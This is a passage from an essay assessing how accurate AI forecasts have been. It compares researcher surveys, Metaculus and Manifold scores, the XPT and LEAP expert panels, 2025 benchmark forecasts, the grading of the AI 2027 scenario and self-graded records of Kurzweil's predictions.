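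The gap matters less when comparing one survey with the next. AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so the falls from 2047 to 2042 and from 2116 to 2098 probably reflect a change of opinion, even if neither date is a good guide to when the event will happen. Grace recommends in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the forecasts be treated as rough estimates.

### From too early to too late?

In 2015, before the first of these surveys, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* argued that forecasts of human-level AI were probably decades too early, mainly because of selection effects. The surveys' milestone forecasts do not show this bias. The 2016 forecasts were too early for some milestones and too late for others, and the clearest errors in the 2022 survey were forecasts that were too late.

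Whether a milestone arrived earlier or later than forecast seems to depend on the kind of task. Most of the milestones that arrived early involved language, code or factual knowledge, and large language models turned out to be good at all three. Four of the six that were overdue in 2023 involved games or folding laundry. The other two, translation and telephone banking, are language tasks, but they are also among the hardest to judge because success depends on which person the machine has to match.

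None of this shows whether 2061 or 2042 is too late a forecast for human-level AI. Researchers can underestimate chatbots and still be too optimistic about how soon machines will do every task, including physical ones.

Forecasts about theorem-proving can be compared more directly with the early predictions, because Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. If the first real case turns out to be from 2026, Simon's forecast was 59 years too early and the 2016 researchers' forecast was 40 years too late.

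## Do forecasting platforms do worse on AI than on other subjects?

Surveys record what researchers think on one occasion, and most of the dates they give are still far in the future. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities on thousands of shorter-term questions, many of them about AI, and people can update their forecasts when they get news. On Metaculus, the community's scores up to 2023 were clearly worse for AI than for other subjects. It is less clear that the forecasters were less skilled at AI, and newer data from another platform show little difference between AI and other subjects.

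### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread probability over a range for a question about a date or quantity. Moderators choose which questions to publish, and only administrators can settle them. According to the platform, administrators leave a question unscored if nobody can establish what happened or if events overturn one of the question's assumptions.

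The main published forecast is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus has numbered the current forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest and used the formula

weight of forecast n ∝ e^√n

With 100 forecasters, the 50th forecast counts about 5% as much as the newest. The combined forecast can therefore respond quickly to news, and using the median limits the influence of outliers. Metaculus leaves bots' forecasts out of the combined forecast and hides it for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't sway later ones.

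Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the result further from 50%.

The platform scores a forecast over the whole time a question is open. Suppose the community gives an event a 40% chance for nine months and 90% for the next three, and then it happens. The Brier score is 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.27. If the answer had become obvious after three months, the score would have been much better, even with the same opening forecast.

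### The 2023 dispute

In March 2023, *exploring metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared scores from Metaculus's track record page. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects, but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25, so the post described the AI forecasts as close to random.

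Metaculus replied that this category held only some of its AI questions. Its staff collected the settled questions from four AI categories. The community scored 0.207 on the 64 yes-or-no questions. The staff used the CRPS to score the 88 questions about quantities. The table converts both sides' figures to skill scores.

| Questions | Combined forecast | Score | Baseline | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
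| All subjects, yes-or-no | Community | 0.126 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| AI, one category, yes-or-no | Community | 0.237 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AI, four categories, yes-or-no | Community | 0.207 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| AI, four categories, yes-or-no | Metaculus | 0.182 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| AI, quantities | Community | 0.096 | 0.172 | 0.44 |
| AI, quantities | Metaculus | 0.103 | 0.172 | 0.40 |

The reply shows that "close to random" was too harsh, but the community's skill score on the wider set of AI questions was only about a third of its score on all subjects.

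The gap remains with a different baseline. One alternative estimates the chance of each event from related questions that had already been settled when the question opened. It scores 0.248 on AI and 0.247 on all subjects, so it was about equally unhelpful for both. In the original AI category, 36.5% of the events happened. A forecaster who knew that in advance could have predicted 36.5% for every question and scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237.

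The skill score for quantities is much higher, at 0.44, but its baseline spreads probability evenly over every value the question allows. That baseline is easy to beat if the range includes many implausible values. The reply also gave no CRPS for other subjects, so we can't tell from these 88 questions whether the community did worse on AI than on other subjects.

Metaculus employees wrote the reply, and one reader asked for the data because of the conflict of interest. The employees pointed to the platform's public data and offered to share their code. A separate tally from the track record page, apparently of the same 64 questions, gives the community 0.210, close to the reply's figure. It gives the Metaculus Prediction 0.160, compared with the reply's 0.182.

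### Skill or difficulty?

Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder to forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average score worse than 0.207 on events whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%.

Metaculus simulated the scores a perfectly calibrated crowd would get. It treated the average Community Prediction for each of the 64 questions as the true probability and drew random outcomes many times. The simulated crowd scored worse than the community's real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score is no evidence that the community was badly calibrated.

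This result is also little evidence that the community was well calibrated. A crowd that couldn't tell the 64 events apart might give each a 25% chance. If 25% is right, this crowd would score worse than 0.207 about 23% of the time, much like the crowd in the simulation. If the true chance is 35%, every forecast is ten percentage points too low, but a test of this kind at the usual 5% standard would miss the error about half the time. The simulation also treats the questions as independent. AI questions often depend on the same developments, so a calibrated crowd's scores would probably vary more than in the simulation, weakening the test further.

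A crowd's forecasts can be biased in one direction even when its Brier score is almost exactly what a calibrated crowd would expect. The forecaster Charles Dillon, whose work Metaculus recommended in its reply, found an example in 2021. He examined 41 resolved questions about whether an AI development would happen by a certain date, using the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. The Brier score was 0.2027, compared with an expected 0.2032 if the forecasts were calibrated. But the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was about 2.5%.

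Calibration does not imply equal skill across subjects. If the community was calibrated on AI, its worse score there means its forecasts were closer to 50% than its forecasts on other subjects.

Harder questions could explain that, but there is also some sign that the community had information it didn't use. In the original AI category, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168, much better than the community's 0.237, although both combined forecasts by the same people. Across all subjects they were nearly equal, at 0.122 and 0.127. Perhaps a few people with good records understood AI better than the median forecaster. But the category had fewer than 50 settled yes-or-no questions, so the gap could be luck, and on questions about quantities the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community. One of the Metaculus researchers noted that the community had been overconfident on its worst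 questions about quantities, and making a forecast more extreme worsens overconfidence.

### Forecasts made earlier

The community's scores can also be broken down by how long before settlement it made each forecast. These figures are from 2023, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before settlement | AI category | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 (46) | 0.092 (1,710) |
| 1 month | 0.205 (40) | 0.112 (1,463) |
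| 6 months | 0.240 (21) | 0.127 (777) |
| 1 year | 0.254 (13) | 0.145 (334) |
| 3 years | 0.292 (1) | 0.133 (57) |
| 5 years | No questions | 0.278 (8) |

AI forecasts scored worse at every time horizon, so the gap isn't just because AI questions stay open longer. Only 21 AI questions were open six months ahead, so the AI column is weak evidence that the community knew almost nothing that early. The three-year figure comes from one question, on which the community's probability was 54 percentage points from the outcome. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.007 on the same question.

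The rows also contain different questions, because a question that was open for two months can't have a score from a year before settlement. In the AI category, the Metaculus Prediction's score is better at one year (0.107) than at one month (0.142). People are unlikely to forecast AI better a year ahead than a month ahead, so the questions that stayed open longer were probably easier for the Metaculus Prediction.

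### Was the community too optimistic about AI?

The results of Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions suggest that the community expected slightly too much progress. The questions had a median length of 77 days, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade.

Dillon also examined 41 questions that asked for a date and provide weak evidence that the community expected events too early. It had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of his analysis, but only two had happened, or arguably three. Of the 30 events it had given less than a 25% chance, three had happened. Six of the seven settled questions were settled earlier than the community expected, but counting only those is misleading because it leaves out events that haven't happened yet.

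On 16 questions about quantities, the community overestimated progress as often as it underestimated it, but its forecasts were overconfident. Only two of the 16 outcomes fell between the community's 25th and 75th percentiles, compared with the eight or so expected from calibrated forecasts.

A larger set of questions about quantities came from a prize tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. The Metaculus Prediction had a mean log score of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all settled questions about quantities on the site.

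To calculate this log score, we take the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that occurred and compare it with a flat curve over the same range:

log score = log (height of the forecast ÷ height of the flat curve)

A score of 0 is no better than the flat curve, and higher scores are better. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.701 means the typical forecast was about twice as high as the flat curve at the correct value, and 2.17 means it was nearly nine times as high. Unlike the CRPS, the log score gives no special credit for near misses, and it has no lower limit.

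The comparison behind this apparently large deficit for AI is unfair in at least two ways. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before settlement, which is unusual on Metaculus, so their final forecasts had less information to draw on. The score also depends on the range the question's author chose. If the author doubles the range by adding values nobody expects, the flat curve becomes half as high and the score rises by 0.69, even though the forecast is no better.

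About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat curve. That is better than it sounds, because even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities won't always beat a flat forecast. With the total of two dice, for example, they would beat it on only two throws out of three, because the unusual totals are less likely than the flat forecast implies. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, which included some of the site's best forecasters and AI safety experts, had a mean log score of 1.766. This was much closer to the site's average, but it comes from only 11 questions.

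Taken together, the tournament's forecasts were neither too high nor too low. The errors differed by subject:

| Subject | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
| Number of publications | Forecasts too high |
| Economic measures | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

These results are only weak evidence that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world come more slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. The publication counts covered periods of about six months and may have depended on when conferences took place. I would put more weight on the benchmark result, because it at least measures what AI can do. It also fits the late milestone forecasts in the 2022 survey of researchers, although most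 of the tournament questions were due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon after.

The benchmark error may not have lasted. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a separate exercise for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Adjusting every 2025 benchmark forecast by a fixed amount to correct for the error in the older tournament would probably have made those forecasts worse.

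### Newer evidence from prediction markets

The figures from the 2023 dispute are more than three years old, and more recent work by Metaculus mostly doesn't measure how well people forecast AI. *ai forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises 11 of its analyses of how well AI systems forecast. Metaculus also reports an average Peer score of 12.9 for the Community Prediction. This score adjusts for difficulty by comparing a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It can't show that the whole crowd is bad at a subject, because the participants' scores on each question add up to zero.

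Prediction markets provide newer data. People buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, with play money in Manifold's case, and the price serves as the forecast. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, gives skill scores for 100 topics at three points in each market's life. The scores compare the accuracy of the market's forecasts with that of simply forecasting each topic's base rate.

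| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6,584 | 0.227 | 0.375 | 0.670 |
| Science | 1,291 | 0.205 | 0.366 | 0.641 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technology | 5,394 | 0.152 | 0.318 | 0.653 |
| Economics | 3,099 | 0.151 | 0.302 | 0.590 |

AI ranks near the middle by the early score, at 42nd of the 100 topics. Traders did somewhat better on politics, but the gap is far smaller than the gap between AI and all subjects on Metaculus. Topics within AI differ more from each other than AI does from politics. The early score is 0.305 for markets about ChatGPT and 0.109 for markets about AI safety.

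These scores suffer from look-ahead bias, as the analysis's author accepted after a reader pointed it out. The author had excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, which nobody can know when a market opens. The author decided to withdraw the post because the bias was hard to fix. It affects every topic, so I expect it to distort the ranking of topics less than their scores, but it could still favour topics with many short-lived or neglected markets.

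Real-money markets can't settle the matter yet. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on two of them, Kalshi and Polymarket, but had no category for AI or technology. The study does show how much calibration can vary with the subject. Le fitted the equation

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price)

where logit(x) is log(x ÷ (1 − x)). If a is close to 0, a b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a b below 1 means that they are too extreme. For politics on Kalshi, b was 1.83 between two days and a week before settlement. If a is treated as 0, a price of 70 cents then corresponds to a chance of about 83%. For weather, b was between 0.69 and 0.97 in the last two days, so prices were too extreme. A platform's overall calibration is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on AI.

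Comparing platforms on identical questions removes differences in difficulty. *Calibration City*, by wasabipesto, matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and found that no platform was best at everything, although Metaculus did best on scientific topics. The same method can't compare accuracy on AI with accuracy on politics, because no question about an election is identical to a question about a language model.

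None of these scores include the forecasts that attract the most interest. Metaculus's long-running question about when someone will announce the first general AI system is still open. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across its AI questions, which also cover export bans and companies' funding, doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast will be accurate. On Manifold, early forecasts for markets that took about a year to settle were barely better than the base rate, and human-level AI may be much more than a year away.

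## How have experts and superforecasters done on AI since 2022?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. This makes it better evidence of whether knowing a lot about AI helps forecasters than scores from Metaculus or Manifold, which anyone can join. The specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress so far, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

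### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

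Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups of their own type, experts with other experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. It couldn't do this for questions about 2050 or 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This gives people a reason to think hard, but it doesn't directly reward accuracy. Written arguments that improved other people's forecasts could also win prizes.

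The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Few of the experts specialised in AI. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for "advanced AI", and five answered a question about AGI.

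### Too little progress in AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
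| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The 21.4% for MATH presumably means a 21.4% chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. A calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on figures like these, because results would land above and below their expectations equally often. To see how unusual the real averages are, suppose that the n results are independent. The chance that a calibrated forecaster's n probabilities add up to s or less, for any s up to 1, is

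chance = sⁿ ÷ n!

The experts' four probabilities add up to 0.985, which gives a chance of about 4%. The superforecasters' add up to 0.389, which gives about 0.1%.

The Olympiad question makes both groups look worse than they should, because it asked for a year and could only have been settled by now if AI won early. Without it, the chances are about 12% for the experts and 0.8% for the superforecasters. The results also aren't really independent, since better language models raised all the scores together. The evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress is still fairly strong, but the evidence that experts did is weak, and the experts' figures may come from only a handful of people.

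Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and similar benchmarks in an earlier experiment, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Some XPT participants argued for earlier AI dates because recent progress had been faster than predicted.

### Too much progress in climate technology

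On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters had expected and 2.1 times what the experts had. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times the real amount and the experts' was 60 times, though a few delayed plants can produce such a ratio when an industry is this small. We can't say whether the climate errors were larger than the AI errors, because the institute's summary gives medians for the climate questions and probabilities for the AI questions.

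Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress on climate technology, but the experts in Meng and colleagues' study underestimated how fast clean energy costs would fall. So the tournament doesn't show that people overestimate every technology except AI.

Part of the contrast may come from what the questions measured. A benchmark score measures the best that any AI system can do, so a single good model can raise it. The carbon capture figure measures how much an entire industry captures in a year, which depends on money, sites and construction as well as working technology. It would be fairer to compare the benchmark score with the best carbon capture efficiency any laboratory had achieved, or to compare the industry's annual total with the number of people who use AI to do mathematics.

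### Equal overall, unequal on AI

Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate about AI. Averaged over all the settled questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Four AI questions have little effect on an average across 38 questions. If experts had beaten superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each of the four AI results in the table, superforecasters could have cancelled that out with an advantage of just 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34 questions, which is far too small to notice on any one of them. The experts' average also combines different people, since the institute scored experts on questions in their own field, so the experts who forecast MATH scores well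 may not be the ones who forecast hydrogen costs badly.

Cautious forecasts did better on many of the other questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this combined forecast beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat the trend baseline.

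It is unclear whether the AI experts are also more likely to be right about human-level AI. They expected advanced AI in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, and do well at expert questions, programming problems and a difficult Atari game. The AI experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with 1% from the superforecasters. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks. But that test covered all subjects and looked at views on risk rather than dates for AGI, so people who were more accurate on AI benchmarks could still be more accurate on AI dates. There are too few settled AI questions answered by the same people to check this.

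The superforecasters' long-range answers also depended on the question, as AI researchers' answers do. Those who later completed a follow-up survey had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, when ChatGPT might have been expected to raise the number. It defined AGI by its effect on the economy, which may be a harder test than convincing Bostrom, and many more superforecasters answered it. No prizes were offered for those answers.

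Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. Hadshar found that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

### A continuing panel

All the XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether forecasters have since learned to expect faster progress. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show this because it has regularly surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since the summer of 2025.

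One early result suggests that experts are still underestimating AI progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least as high as the median expert expected by the end of 2030.

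A reader pointed out that the surprising result came from a set of only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question counts the best score of any model, so one lucky model is enough to raise the result. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but a larger test could show a smaller error.

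In the wave behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel also predicted near-term progress in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Those forecasts are still very recent, but other forecasts of time horizons and benchmarks for 2025 have already been scored.

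### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents found the survey mainly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

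The table uses results from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The last column is the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected. A figure above 1 means the change was larger than forecast.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
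| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
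| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks, except for Cybench. That is slightly generous, because Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the error to nearly 13 percentage points. OSWorld's tasks also changed during the year, so the scores from the start and end of the year aren't quite comparable.

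The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck too. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made afterwards were slightly too high, so the combined median happened to be almost perfect.

Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark results are encouraging, but each percentage depends on a single outcome, so one surprising model in December 2025 could have made most people's ranges miss at once.

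The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions settled, all as "yes", after median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, almost the same as always saying 50%. The forecast for weapons was low because many respondents doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

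Respondents who expected human-level AI (machines that can do every task) by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores mean little for human-level AI.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario contains enough numbers to be checked along the way, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) the group found that progress in 2025 had been at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

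Pace here means the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a score rises by 20 points in six months in the scenario but takes a year to do so in reality, the pace is 0.5. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score rose to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

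The group averaged the multipliers within each category and then combined the categories, which gives 58–66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less central to AI progress than what the systems can do. Computing power was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%.

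The forecast depends on which average is used. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The group expects growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, so its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Grading one's own forecast involves other choices that an outsider might make differently. METR's time horizon for coding tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error. The corrected path better reflects what the model implied, but someone scoring the forecast as readers saw it would have good reason to use 0.66.

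The grade for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, is even harder to interpret because it compares an old guess with a new one. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, AI Futures Project explained that the grade was low, at 17%, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of where uplift started. METR had found in a trial that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. AI Futures Project now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, and says it wishes it had better estimates.

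The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but it did so without a numerical rule. It acknowledges that one passage about how companies train their models was already true when the scenario came out, and that the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months when the real lead was about zero to two months.

An assessment from outside the group was more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in early October 2025, estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario. Over six months, that is about 83% of the scenario's pace, whereas the group's figure of 65% would mean a delay of about two months. The one-month difference is small enough that it could come from which predictions each assessor emphasised.

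The scenario can't be used to assess calibration, even with an agreed figure for pace, because it is a single path with no probabilities attached. But the group overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025, and it moved its own forecasts for human-level AI later over that year.

### Faster capabilities, slower adoption?

AI capabilities advanced faster than forecast in the XPT and LEAP results, but the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts were mixed and AI 2027's were too high. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, says on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high. These results don't all fit the popular summary that AI has become capable faster than people forecast while its use has spread more slowly.

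The difference probably has more to do with the forecasters than with AI. Superforecasters and a broad range of experts underestimated progress. The people who got it about right or overestimated it mostly followed AI closely and expected human-level AI soon. Anyone correcting a new benchmark forecast for past errors therefore needs to know who made it.

The evidence on adoption is also divided. Revenue is the clearest measure with a known outcome, and it grew much faster than even people who expected AI to transform the world had forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Even tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Cotra's revenue forecast was also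 much too low.

Other evidence fits slow adoption better. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that the older tournament's forecasts of economic measures were slightly too high, though this could be chance. Executives' promised dates for self-driving cars were years too early. AI agents that use a computer on someone's behalf weren't widely used in 2025, but AI 2027 had predicted this, so their adoption didn't fall short of that forecast.

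Public concern about technology rose much less than the survey's respondents expected, but it is a poor measure of adoption because people can use AI every day without considering it the country's most important problem. Revenue is also an imperfect measure because it shows how much customers spend, not how much they benefit. A company might pay for coding tools that make its programmers slower, as METR's trial suggests could happen with early-2025 tools. The tools might also make programmers much faster. When Anthropic surveyed its own technical staff more recently, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed, though staff were estimating their own productivity.

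Some of LEAP's unresolved questions would test the effects of adoption more directly. For example, the median expert expects people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, the same share as now but down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. If the share falls further, AI could be replacing junior staff faster than experts forecast, although some of the panel's forecasters attribute the low share to the wider economy.

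## How do vague wording, selective records and unfinished deadlines change the score?

LEAP's question about new hires specifies a quantity, a set of companies and a period, so anyone with the figures could settle it. Most long-range forecasts are far less exact. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how well people forecast ten or more years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past attempts. Forecasters often used vague wording and rarely said how confident they were. They also had little incentive to be accurate, because usually nobody planned to check the results.

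The same forecaster can score very well or very badly depending on the judge. Published estimates of the share of futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions that came true range from 7% to 94%.

### What counts as coming true

Some old forecasts are easy to judge because they give a number. One from 1977 said that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and one from 1972 gave a figure for carbon dioxide in the air. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to judge. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it could only pass IQ tests, or only do something like play chess. A judge who wants general intelligence would call the forecast wrong, but one who accepts chess could call it correct, since Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov three years before the deadline.

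Vague wording can also change the size of an error. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as that store, the date the forecast came true shifts by decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem. AI Impacts recounts that two researchers, asked in interviews about AI "roughly as good as humans", interpreted the phrase differently. Pei Wang took it to mean AI that processes information by roughly the same principles as people, though not necessarily with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. A survey that recorded only their dates would have made this difference in definition look like a disagreement about timing.

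A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. People disagree about where a city ends, and the team checking the forecast for Mullins found figures for other years but not for 2000.

When forecasters don't state their confidence, even a reliable hit rate is hard to interpret. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

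### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% of his 147 predictions about 2009 were correct and that 78% were right "exactly to the year". He had published them in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and graded them himself in a 2010 report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. According to *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. But "entirely correct" meant correct as of the end of 2009, so a prediction could qualify even if the technology had arrived in 2003, and "exactly to the year" overstates how precise the predictions were.

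Kurzweil had graded the same book before and given himself an even higher score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 108 predictions that time and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong wanted an independent assessment, so he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that 42% of the grades from his nine volunteers were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In a second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, 30% of the grades were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false.

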